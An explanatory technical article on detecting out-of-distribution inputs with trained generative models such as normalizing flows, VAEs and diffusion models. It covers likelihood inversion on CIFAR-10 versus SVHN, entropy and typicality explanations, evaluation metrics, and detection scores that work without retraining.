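# Out-of-distribution detection with an already trained generative model, compared with retraining the model

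## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and when is it plug-and-play?

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as the data a model learned from. Data from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all other data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Detection matters because a neural network produces an output for any input of the right shape, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a predicted class probability of 91%.

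A deep generative model seems well suited to out-of-distribution detection. It is a neural network trained to fit a probability distribution to a set of examples. It can generate new examples and, in many designs, compute how probable a given example is. An unfamiliar input should have low density under the model. Someone who already has such a model can compute a score from it without changing it, or retrain it so that the score better separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

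A standard test for out-of-distribution detection is whether a detector using a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs of dogs, horses, trucks and seven other classes, can flag images from SVHN, which are house numbers in the same format. No person would confuse the two. The pair became a standard test partly because the obvious approach, flagging images to which the model gives low likelihood, fails on it. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that several kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 give the house numbers higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

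Not all OOD data look this different from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) uses "far-OOD" for images from another dataset or imaging modality and "near-OOD" for classes held out of the same dataset, such as a disease absent from the training images. Near-OOD images tend to be harder to detect, so a detector's success on house numbers is weak evidence that it will detect them.

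A detector consists of a detection score $s(x)$, which is one number per input, and a threshold $\tau$. If higher scores mean more OOD-like, the detector flags $x$ when $s(x) > \tau$ and accepts it otherwise. The threshold comes from a calibration set of ID data kept out of training. With $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, the detector will flag about 5% of ID inputs regardless of the OOD data, or roughly 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. ID data alone cannot determine how many house numbers the detector catches at that threshold.

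This rule is a one-sided test. A two-sided test flags scores far above or far below the ID values, which makes sense when nobody knows whether OOD scores will be higher or lower.

### What each kind of model offers a detector

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN for images, treat an image as a sequence of pixel values and predict each value from the ones before it:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

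The sum is an exact log-likelihood.

Normalizing flows reach an exact likelihood by another route. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a latent vector $z = f(x)$ of the same dimension, and training fits the $z$ values to a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then converts the density of $z$ into a density for $x$:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

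The second term corrects for stretching. In one dimension, if $z = 2x$ and $z$ is standard normal, then $x$ has half the spread of $z$, so its density near zero is twice as high, and the determinant term adds $\log 2$. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the matrix of derivatives is 3,072 by 3,072, and its determinant would normally be slow to compute. Flows such as Glow avoid this with coupling layers. Each coupling layer copies half of the vector unchanged and uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for the other half, so the layer's log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales.

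Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, $-\log p(x) / (d \log 2)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions (3,072 here). A lower figure means a more likely image.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives only a lower bound. Its decoder defines $p(x \mid z)$, the probability of an image given a latent vector $z$, and the likelihood of $x$ is an integral over all possible $z$, which is intractable in high dimensions. A second network, the encoder, supplies a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over latent vectors that could have produced $x$. Together they yield

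$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds $x$ well, and the second penalises an encoder output far from the prior $p(z)$. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is itself a KL divergence, between $q(z \mid x)$ and the exact distribution of $z$ given $x$, and it varies from input to input. So a low value can mean an unlikely image, or merely an encoder that fits this particular image badly.

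Diffusion models learn from images with added Gaussian noise, at levels from almost none to nothing but noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise in the noisy image $x_t$, and up to a scale factor that prediction is a gradient:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \approx -\sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of training images after noise of level $t$, and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the noise. Much of the literature calls this gradient "the score" or "the Stein score", but "gradient of the log-density" is safer because it avoids confusion with the detection score. At every noise level, the gradient gives the direction in which the image would become more likely and how quickly the log-density rises in that direction, but not the log-density itself. Computing a likelihood requires integrating a differential equation along the path from image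 to noise, and Abdi and colleagues note that the result has the same weaknesses as other likelihoods.

Generative adversarial networks, the other well-known family of generative models, produce samples but no usable likelihood, so Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their tests.

### Two metrics, and one that moves with the test set

Suppose a detector gives twenty photographs the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 and five images of house numbers the scores 6.5, 18.5, 21, 25 and 30.

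The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input. The house number at 6.5 outscores six photographs, the one at 18.5 outscores eighteen, and the other three outscore all twenty. That makes 84 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the score separates the two sets well but has its sign reversed.

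The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is measured at a single threshold, and its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) takes ID as positive. The detector then has to accept 95% of the photographs, or nineteen of the twenty, so the threshold sits just above 19. The detector also accepts two of the five house numbers, so the false positive rate is 40%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) takes OOD as positive. The detector then has to flag at least 95% of the house numbers, which means all five, so the threshold drops below 6.5. At that threshold it wrongly flags fourteen of the twenty photographs, a false positive rate of 70%.

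Both figures come from the same scores, and a table would label either one "FPR95". Papers still differ on the convention. *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks* (2024) treats OOD as the positive class, with the true positive rate set at 80%. The ID-positive version is closer to how a detector works in use, because one can set its threshold without OOD examples. AUROC is the same under either convention because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

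Now suppose the detector receives 200 photographs instead of 20, with each of the old photograph scores occurring ten times. It ranks the house number as more OOD than the photograph in 840 of 1,000 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.84. Both false positive rates also stay the same. But precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, falls. With the threshold just above 19, the detector used to flag three house numbers and one photograph, a precision of 75%. It now flags three house numbers and ten photographs, a precision of 23%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over the thresholds, falls from 0.79 to 0.64, although the detector is the same.

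Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general relation. With OOD as the positive class and $r$ as the ratio of OOD to ID inputs,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{FPR}/r}$$

where TPR is the share of OOD inputs flagged and FPR the share of ID inputs flagged. Neither share depends on $r$, which is why the ROC curve stays where it is.

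The AUPR of a useless detector also varies, since it equals the share of OOD inputs in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one OOD example to five ID examples, which puts chance at about 0.17. With the full test sets of CIFAR-10 (10,000 ID images) and SVHN (26,032 OOD images), chance is 0.72. An AUPR of 0.70 is therefore well above chance in the first set-up and slightly below it in the second.

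Researchers disagree about which metric to prefer. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots mislead when one class is rare, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a simulated case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) counters that whether a metric should depend on prevalence is a matter of context, which seems right. AUROC is the better choice for comparing detectors across papers whose test sets differ in size, because the ratio of OOD to ID inputs in a benchmark just reflects which files the researchers downloaded. But the expected ratio matters a great deal when a detector is in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ID inputs has a precision of about 2% by Williams's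 formula, so nearly all its alarms are false.

### From reading a model to retraining it

Methods that detect OOD inputs with a generative model differ in how much they change the model. The simplest methods keep the model frozen, compute a likelihood, a bound or a gradient, and compare it with a threshold. They use ID data only for calibration.

The next option is to fit statistics on ID data. Abdi and colleagues add up a diffusion model's gradients, and their rate of change, over five noise steps. They then fit a kernel density estimate (in effect a smoothed histogram) to these scores on ID validation images, and flag test images whose scores are improbable under it. In one version, they use a single diffusion model, trained on one medical dataset, for several others. The new ID data are then used only to fit the density, so the density determines which of the model's scores count as familiar.

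A detector can also use a component from outside the original model, such as an encoder trained elsewhere, whose features replace raw pixels, or a second generative model. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) describes two examples that use a second model. One takes the ratio of the original model's likelihood to that of a background model trained on randomly perturbed copies of the data. The other corrects the likelihood by the length of the losslessly compressed image, so an ordinary file compressor serves as the second model. Both leave the original model unchanged, but detection depends partly on the second model.

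Xiao and colleagues propose a heavier intervention, a brief update for each test input. They keep a VAE's decoder fixed and run some optimisation steps on the encoder, using only the test image, to raise the lower bound. The detection score is the resulting gain in estimated log-likelihood. An ID image should gain little, since training already fitted the encoder to images like it, while an OOD image may gain a lot. They restart from the trained encoder for each new image. A variant optimises only the mean and variance of the latent distribution for that image and leaves all network weights unchanged. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the encoder version reached an AUROC of 0.875, and the latent-only version was slightly lower at 0.843.

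The most extensive intervention is retraining with a new objective. Hendrycks and colleagues' outlier exposure method adds a loss term for auxiliary examples known to be outliers. For a density model, this term is a ranking loss that pushes the outliers' log-probability below that of ID examples. "Retraining" can also mean training with the same objective on new ID data, as when Abdi and colleagues describe a model retrained for each dataset. This changes which data the model treats as familiar but does not in itself improve detection.

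A plug-and-play detector uses a trained generative model without changing its parameters or training objective, though it may fit simple statistics on in-distribution (ID) data, such as a density over the model's scores. A detector that adds a ready-made encoder or compressor also counts as plug-and-play, but its results then depend partly on that component. A method that changes the loss, architecture or training data to improve detection is a training-time method, even if it only fine-tunes the model for a few epochs.

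Two cases are hard to classify as plug-and-play. A background model trained for the purpose leaves the main checkpoint (the saved parameters) unchanged, but it needs its own training run, which is much more than computing simple statistics. The encoder version of likelihood regret temporarily changes parameters, so it isn't plug-and-play on a strict reading, but the latent-only version qualifies.

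The definition is silent about OOD data, and a fixed network does not guarantee that a method does without them. ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues for classifiers, requires no retraining, yet they tuned its two settings on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. (They also report that the choice of tuning images hardly matters.)

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey by Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), groups detectors differently, by how they use a "base task" model, usually a classifier or a network that outlines organs and lesions. "Model reuse" detectors take this model as it is, and the survey calls them plug-and-play. "Retraining" detectors train the base model again from scratch so that it produces both its prediction and an OOD score. "Independent training" detectors train a separate network to use alongside the base model. VAEs and diffusion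 models fall under independent training because a hospital with a trained classifier would still have to train the generative model.

So the same diffusion detector can be plug-and-play for someone who has the diffusion model and an extra training job for someone who has only a classifier. Both descriptions are correct; they start counting from different models. If the generative model takes the place of the base model, most of the survey's division carries over:

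| Intervention | Parameters of the generative model | Plug-and-play? | Nearest heading in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the frozen model | Unchanged | Yes | Model reuse |
| Fit statistics on ID data | Unchanged | Yes | Model reuse |
| Add a ready-made encoder or compressor | Unchanged | Yes, with outside help | Model reuse |
| Train a second model | Unchanged | No, it needs its own training run | Independent training |
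| Update for each test input | Encoder changes briefly, or only the latent values do | Only if no weights change | None |
| Retrain with a new objective | Changed | No | Retraining |

The survey counts a process as training only if it involves backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients through a network, so fitting a logistic regression on the model's features is still reuse. This matches the allowance for simple statistics. The definition does not settle whether updating the model for each input counts as training, because ODIN also backpropagates for every test image, to decide how to perturb it, and Hong and colleagues list ODIN under model reuse. Unlike the encoder version of likelihood regret, though, ODIN uses the gradient to change the image and never the weights.

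## Why can a well-trained generative model rate unfamiliar inputs as likely?

Whether to retrain a generative model depends on why its likelihood fails as a detection score. If the model has learned the wrong distribution, better training should fix the problem. If the model is accurate but the detector uses its output poorly, a different detection score might be enough.

Likelihood inversion, in which a model rates unfamiliar inputs as more likely than the kind of data it was trained on, also occurs with datasets other than CIFAR-10 (photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). Nalisnick and colleagues also found that a Glow flow trained on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) gives higher likelihood to MNIST (handwritten digits), and that one trained on CelebA (celebrity faces) gives higher likelihood to SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet (a large, varied photograph collection) gives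 higher likelihood to SVHN and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. The inversion occurs in only one direction, so a Glow trained on SVHN does not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

The table gives their averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. The last column shows how well a Glow does on the same OOD images when trained on images of that kind.

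| Glow trained on | ID test images | OOD test images | OOD images under their own Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |

The gap for CIFAR-10 is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats (the natural-log equivalent of bits) across the 3,072 dimensions of an image. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured AUROCs for the same pair of datasets of 0.055 with Glow and 0.060 with RealNVP, an earlier flow. When trained on SVHN instead, both flows scored above 0.98 against CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

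Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods was shifted above the CIFAR-10 one, so a few odd images were not responsible. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. The likelihood curves never crossed during training, so stopping early would not have helped. PixelCNN and a VAE also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

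### A perfect model can fail too

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain inversion with a short piece of algebra. Let $P$ be the ID distribution, $Q$ the OOD distribution with density $q$, and $p_\theta$ the model's density. For any input,

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log q(x) - \log \frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

Averaging over inputs from $Q$ turns the last term into a KL divergence:

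$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Here $H(Q) = -\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q(x)]$ is the entropy of $Q$, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The same holds for $P$, and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

A one-sided test that flags low likelihoods works only if the left-hand side is positive. The first term on the right helps because it grows as the model fits the OOD data worse. The second term is the model's misfit on ID data. The two entropies do not depend on the model, so if $H(P)$ is much larger than $H(Q)$, the sum can be negative even for a perfect model.

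Take $P$ to be a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, $N(0, I)$, and $Q$ a Gaussian with the same centre and half the spread, $N(0, 0.25I)$. Suppose the model equals $P$ exactly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \tfrac{3072}{2}(0.25 - 1 - \ln 0.25) \approx 977$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta) = 0$$

$$H(Q) - H(P) = \tfrac{3072}{2} \ln 0.25 \approx -2129$$

The total is $977 - 0 - 2129 = -1152$ nats, so on average the perfect model gives OOD inputs a much higher likelihood than ID inputs.

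Here, the OOD input has the higher log-likelihood in almost every pair of one ID and one OOD input, not just on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the share of such pairs. If the OOD log-likelihood exceeds the ID one by $\mu$ on average, and the difference has variance $\sigma^2$, the OOD input scores higher in at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$ of pairs. With $\mu = 1152$ and $\sigma^2 = 1632$, that is more than 99.8% of pairs, so the AUROC is below 0.002.

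The two distributions are still easy to tell apart by the norm (length) of their vectors, which is about 55.4 ± 0.7 for ID vectors and 27.7 ± 0.35 for OOD vectors. A threshold at 40 separates them almost without error. The model already provides the information this requires, because its log-density is a constant minus half the squared norm. A two-sided test on the same log-likelihood would therefore catch essentially every OOD input. The one-sided test fails because it flags only unusually low likelihoods, and the OOD inputs have unusually high ones.

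### Typical sets and low entropy

In the Gaussian example, density is highest at the origin, where it is $e^{1536}$ times the density at a norm of 55.4. But there is so little volume near the origin that samples almost never land there. Nearly all of them fall in a thin shell called the typical set, where the log-likelihood is close to its average of $-H(P)$. In a 2019 follow-up, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem discuss, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that real models behave the same way, and that a detector should flag inputs whose likelihoods differ from those of the training data. The constant-colour images fit this account well, since they have the highest likelihood and look nothing like a CIFAR-10 photograph.

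Typicality is an incomplete explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that high-density inputs can be atypical, but object that this is true of high-dimensional distributions in general and doesn't explain why flows assign high likelihood to structured natural images in particular. Testing for typicality also doesn't guarantee detection, because OOD data can have ordinary likelihoods. When their flows trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on CelebA faces, the AUROC was 0.56 for RealNVP and 0.53 for Glow. If the two likelihood distributions largely coincide, as those figures suggest, a two-sided test won't help much either.

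What counts as typical is also somewhat arbitrary. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, compare the norm of a Gaussian vector with the average of its coordinates. The origin has a very atypical norm but a typical average of zero. In 3,072 dimensions, a vector with every coordinate equal to 1 has a typical norm of 55.4, but its average is about 55 standard deviations from zero. Any test based on the likelihood alone, one-sided or two-sided, would accept this vector.

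Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy account also considers the OOD data. SVHN and MNIST are simpler than CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST and presumably have lower entropy, which would explain why inversion runs in only one direction. Nobody can compute these entropies directly, but the table above puts limits on them. KL divergence is never negative, so any model's average bits per dimension on a dataset is at least the dataset's true entropy. SVHN's entropy is therefore at most 2.057 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 Glow needs 2.389 on SVHN, so its divergence from SVHN is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 707 nats per image. By this measure the CIFAR-10 model fits SVHN badly, but the entropy gap outweighs the bad fit. This explanation fails only if CIFAR-10's entropy is no higher than SVHN's, which would put it at 2.057 bits per dimension or less. Glow gets 3.464 on CIFAR-10, and the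 full-size version gets 3.35. An undiscovered model might close that gap, but it would have to be far better than Glow.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy account by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers but not to the ID images. Noise raises entropy, so the inversion should disappear. It did for Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, where the AUROC rose steadily with the noise and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. However, noise also changes $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, and Kim and Yoon's theoretical bound uses only the fact that this term cannot be negative. A model that gave very low likelihood to noisy images would produce the same curve.

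The noise experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues gave in 2018. They approximated the likelihood gap for a restricted version of Glow, in which every input has the same determinant term, and found that its sign depends only on pixel variances. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as $Q$ sits inside $P$ in the Gaussian example. They also showed that greying an image, which shrinks its variance, raises its likelihood. But summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the variance in one colour channel is 49.6 for SVHN and 61.9 for CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds only 0.1 to the SVHN figure. If Kim and Yoon scaled their pixels in the same way, their noise reversed the ranking while barely changing the variance gap. Their Glow was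 not the restricted version, so this doesn't refute the 2018 derivation, but overall variance can hardly be the main cause in ordinary flows.

### Flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours

Weak noise barely changes a pixel's variance, but it disrupts the close similarity between neighbouring pixels in a flat patch of colour. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, much of the likelihood that flows assign to an image comes from that similarity.

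Many of RealNVP's coupling layers split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern and shift and scale only half of them, so each changed pixel has unchanged neighbours. Large scales raise the likelihood through the determinant term, but they can also produce large latent values, which are improbable under the Gaussian. Scales can be large while latent values stay small only if the shift, which the layer computes from the unchanged pixels, cancels the changed pixel's value almost exactly. If the shift leaves an error of 0.1, the layer can multiply it by 10 to get a latent value of 1. If the error is 0.01, the layer can multiply it by 100 to get the same latent value, and the larger scale adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats for that pixel. An image therefore gets high likelihood if its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever the image shows.

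Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on images of clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well, and that its scales were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism by replacing the checkerboard mask with horizontal halves, so that each layer updates the top of the image from the bottom or the reverse. The first layer predicted its half poorly, but the second and third reconstructed theirs almost perfectly. They did so even for digits, although a network trained on clothing cannot infer the top of a digit from its bottom. This is possible because the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decodes it, which the paper calls coupling layer co-adaptation. Like prediction from neighbouring pixels, it works for a flow on images unlike its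 training data.

Coupling-layer co-adaptation can't be the general cause of inversion, since PixelCNN and VAEs have no coupling layers and still show inversion. Prediction from neighbouring pixels is a better candidate. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from earlier ones, some of which are adjacent, so it can exploit the same correlations.

In another experiment, RealNVP was trained on features from EfficientNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels. Likelihood was still the detection score. The AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.06 to above 0.99 for CelebA against SVHN. The features still have 1,792 dimensions, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the failure on pixels.

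### Is the model simply wrong?

Zhang and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, think that poor model fit is the most likely cause. They assume that ID and OOD data do not overlap, so no image could come from both distributions. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give every house number in SVHN a density of zero, and the average log-likelihood of SVHN would be minus infinity. Real models give SVHN a high, finite average, so they must be wrong about house numbers. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

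The Gaussian example, where a perfect model fails, doesn't contradict this because it makes a different assumption about overlap. Both Gaussians have positive density everywhere, so formally they overlap completely, even though nobody would confuse a sample from one with a sample from the other. We can't tell from 50,000 photographs whether the CIFAR-10 distribution has zero density at an image of a house number or just an extremely small one.

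A small change to the example shows how little the ID data constrain the density a model gives to OOD inputs. Suppose we set the perfect model's density to zero wherever the norm is below 40 and rescale the rest. The removed region held less than $e^{-260}$ of the probability, so no realistic amount of ID data could distinguish the new model from the old one. But the new model gives practically every OOD input zero density, so the one-sided test now works.

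Kirichenko and colleagues prove a similar result in the opposite direction. Given any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, there is another density that agrees with the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the OOD images. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images, which contain little of the probability, and moves the rest near the OOD images. Since both densities have the same training likelihood, the density a model assigns away from the training data depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies built into its architecture and training procedure.

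### Even the right density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee detection of out-of-distribution inputs, because density depends on how one represents the data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem consider this argument complementary to their own.

A one-dimensional example shows how density depends on the choice of coordinates. Let ID data follow a standard normal distribution, and replace each value $x$ by $u = F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the share of the distribution below $x$. The new values are uniform between 0 and 1, so they all have density 1. An input at $x = 6$, which had a tiny density before, is now at $u \approx 0.999999999$ and also has density 1, so a likelihood threshold can't separate it from ordinary inputs. The transformation is invertible, so it loses no information. Another invertible transformation could give the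 same input a higher density than typical ID data. Pixel values are also one choice of coordinates, and recording brightness on a logarithmic scale would change every image's likelihood.

The argument shows only that likelihood in pixel coordinates isn't guaranteed to detect OOD inputs. It can still work, and does so very well for flows trained on SVHN. The ratio of two densities stays the same under a change of coordinates, because both are multiplied by the same factor. Li and colleagues point out that a detector should compute this kind of ratio. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is OOD depends on $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a generative model trained on ID data supplies only the denominator.

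In one example, a model that fits the ID data worse detects OOD data better. ID data follow $N(0,1)$, OOD data follow $N(2,1)$, and the model is $N(\mu, 1)$. The best fit is $\mu = 0$, where the AUROC is about 0.86. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the fit becomes arbitrarily bad, but the AUROC rises to 0.92 because the model then ranks inputs by how far right they lie. This works only because the OOD data are on the right. If they were centred on $-2$ instead, the AUROC would be 0.08 for the badly fitting model and still 0.86 for the well-fitting one. Someone who doesn't know where OOD data will appear therefore still has good reason to prefer the better fit.

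Li and colleagues then looked for the same conflict in trained models, in three experiments:

- They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet classifier, with one Gaussian per class, and gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to ID data got steadily worse, and detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the training set, got steadily better.
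- They trained RealNVP models of several sizes on CelebA and tested them against CIFAR-10. The models with the lowest ID likelihood detected poorly. Detection improved with likelihood up to a point and then declined.
- They used the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, as a detection score. (The loss approximates a bound on the likelihood.) It did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on a collection of textures, which the model could often reconstruct from noisy versions.

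These results show that a better density model is not necessarily a better detector, but they are much weaker evidence that worse models detect better. The mixture experiment is about a classifier's features. The RealNVP experiment covers only one pair of datasets, and the worst density models in it were also bad detectors.

A well-trained model may rate unfamiliar inputs as likely partly because a full density contains detail irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, an accurate model gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. Dogs then look far more OOD than cats, which is useless for detecting other animals.

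### What retraining could change

If misestimation is the cause, training a better model of the same ID data should help. The RealNVP experiment suggests that it helps only at first, while the model is very poor. On Kirichenko's account, a larger flow of the same design can exploit local correlations just as easily, so there is no reason to expect much improvement from it. The account suggests retraining on different inputs, such as the EfficientNet features, or with an architecture that makes it harder to predict from neighbouring pixels.

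The entropy account gives less reason for ordinary retraining. A better fit can reduce only $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which is already zero in the Gaussian example. The more natural remedy is to keep the model fixed and change the detection score. The new score can be two-sided, as in the typical-set account, or it can divide the model's likelihood by that of a reference model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that this division cancels $H(Q)$ on average, leaving only the difference between the two models' divergences from the OOD data.

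Under the entropy account, retraining can still help if it raises $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, as cutting out the centre of the Gaussian did. But that cut required knowing where the OOD data were. Le Lan and Dinh's argument similarly implies that no amount of density training is enough without some assumption about the representation or the OOD data.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP, a normalizing flow, to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of SVHN house numbers. The flow separated the two datasets cleanly, so it had the capacity to tell them apart. But it gave CelebA faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. When they used CelebA as the negative examples instead, the flow separated the faces from CIFAR-10 but gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

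## What can be read from a fixed flow, VAE or autoregressive model?

A detector that doesn't retrain the model can change only the detection score. The score can measure how unusual the likelihood is instead of how low it is, compare the likelihood with a second estimate, split it into parts, or ignore it and use the latent vector. In the formulas below, a higher score $s(x)$ always means that $x$ is more OOD-like.

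### Distance from the usual likelihood

The typical-set account suggests flagging any input whose log-likelihood is far from the ID average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs that are either all ID or all OOD:

$$s(x_1, \dots, x_M) = \left| -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat{H} \right|$$

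Here $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. In theory it could also be estimated from the model's own samples, but this gave markedly worse detection in preliminary experiments. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of many batches of size $M$, drawn with replacement from held-out ID images. Nothing else needs fitting, and a test requires one likelihood evaluation per input.

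The test detects far more with larger batches. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Averaging over ten images shrinks the random spread by a factor of about 3.2 but leaves the shift between the datasets unchanged. Most applications, however, need a decision about a single image. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.870 for the test on single images ($M = 1$), with CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.064 for the plain likelihood of the same Glow models.

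The test fails when OOD inputs have ordinary likelihoods. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the CIFAR-10 test set had an average log-likelihood closer to the training average than CelebA's own test set did, so no threshold could flag CIFAR-10 without also flagging CelebA. Whether the test fails depends on the model as well as the data. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of batches from NotMNIST (letters in assorted typefaces), even with 25 images per batch, whereas with a VAE trained on the same data it flagged 99% of two-image batches.

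For single images, typicality can be worse than guessing. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested it in *The Signal in the Noise* on continuous normalizing flows, which replace the stack of invertible layers with a differential equation that gradually turns an image into noise. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the AUROC was 0.421. CIFAR-10 contains both very plain and very busy images, so its likelihoods vary widely, and the likelihoods of CelebA faces are closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of many CIFAR-10 images. Against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.790, but the images with the highest scores were mostly CIFAR-10 images with flat backgrounds.

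### Correcting for simple images

Flat backgrounds get high likelihood because their pixels are easy to predict, and a file compressor exploits the same regularity. Serrà and colleagues therefore proposed subtracting the length of the compressed image, $L(x)$, from its negative log-likelihood:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x)$$

Both terms are in bits. One compresses the image, for example as a PNG file, and subtracts one term from the other, so only the threshold has to be fitted on ID data. *DOI* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) explains the formula as a likelihood ratio in which the compressor acts as a universal model of images, $\mathcal{M}_0$, with $L(x) = -\log_2 p(x \mid \mathcal{M}_0)$.

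The CIFAR-10 Glow from the previous section needed 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. The correction gives the house numbers a higher average score than the photographs only if the compressor also needs at least 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for the house numbers.

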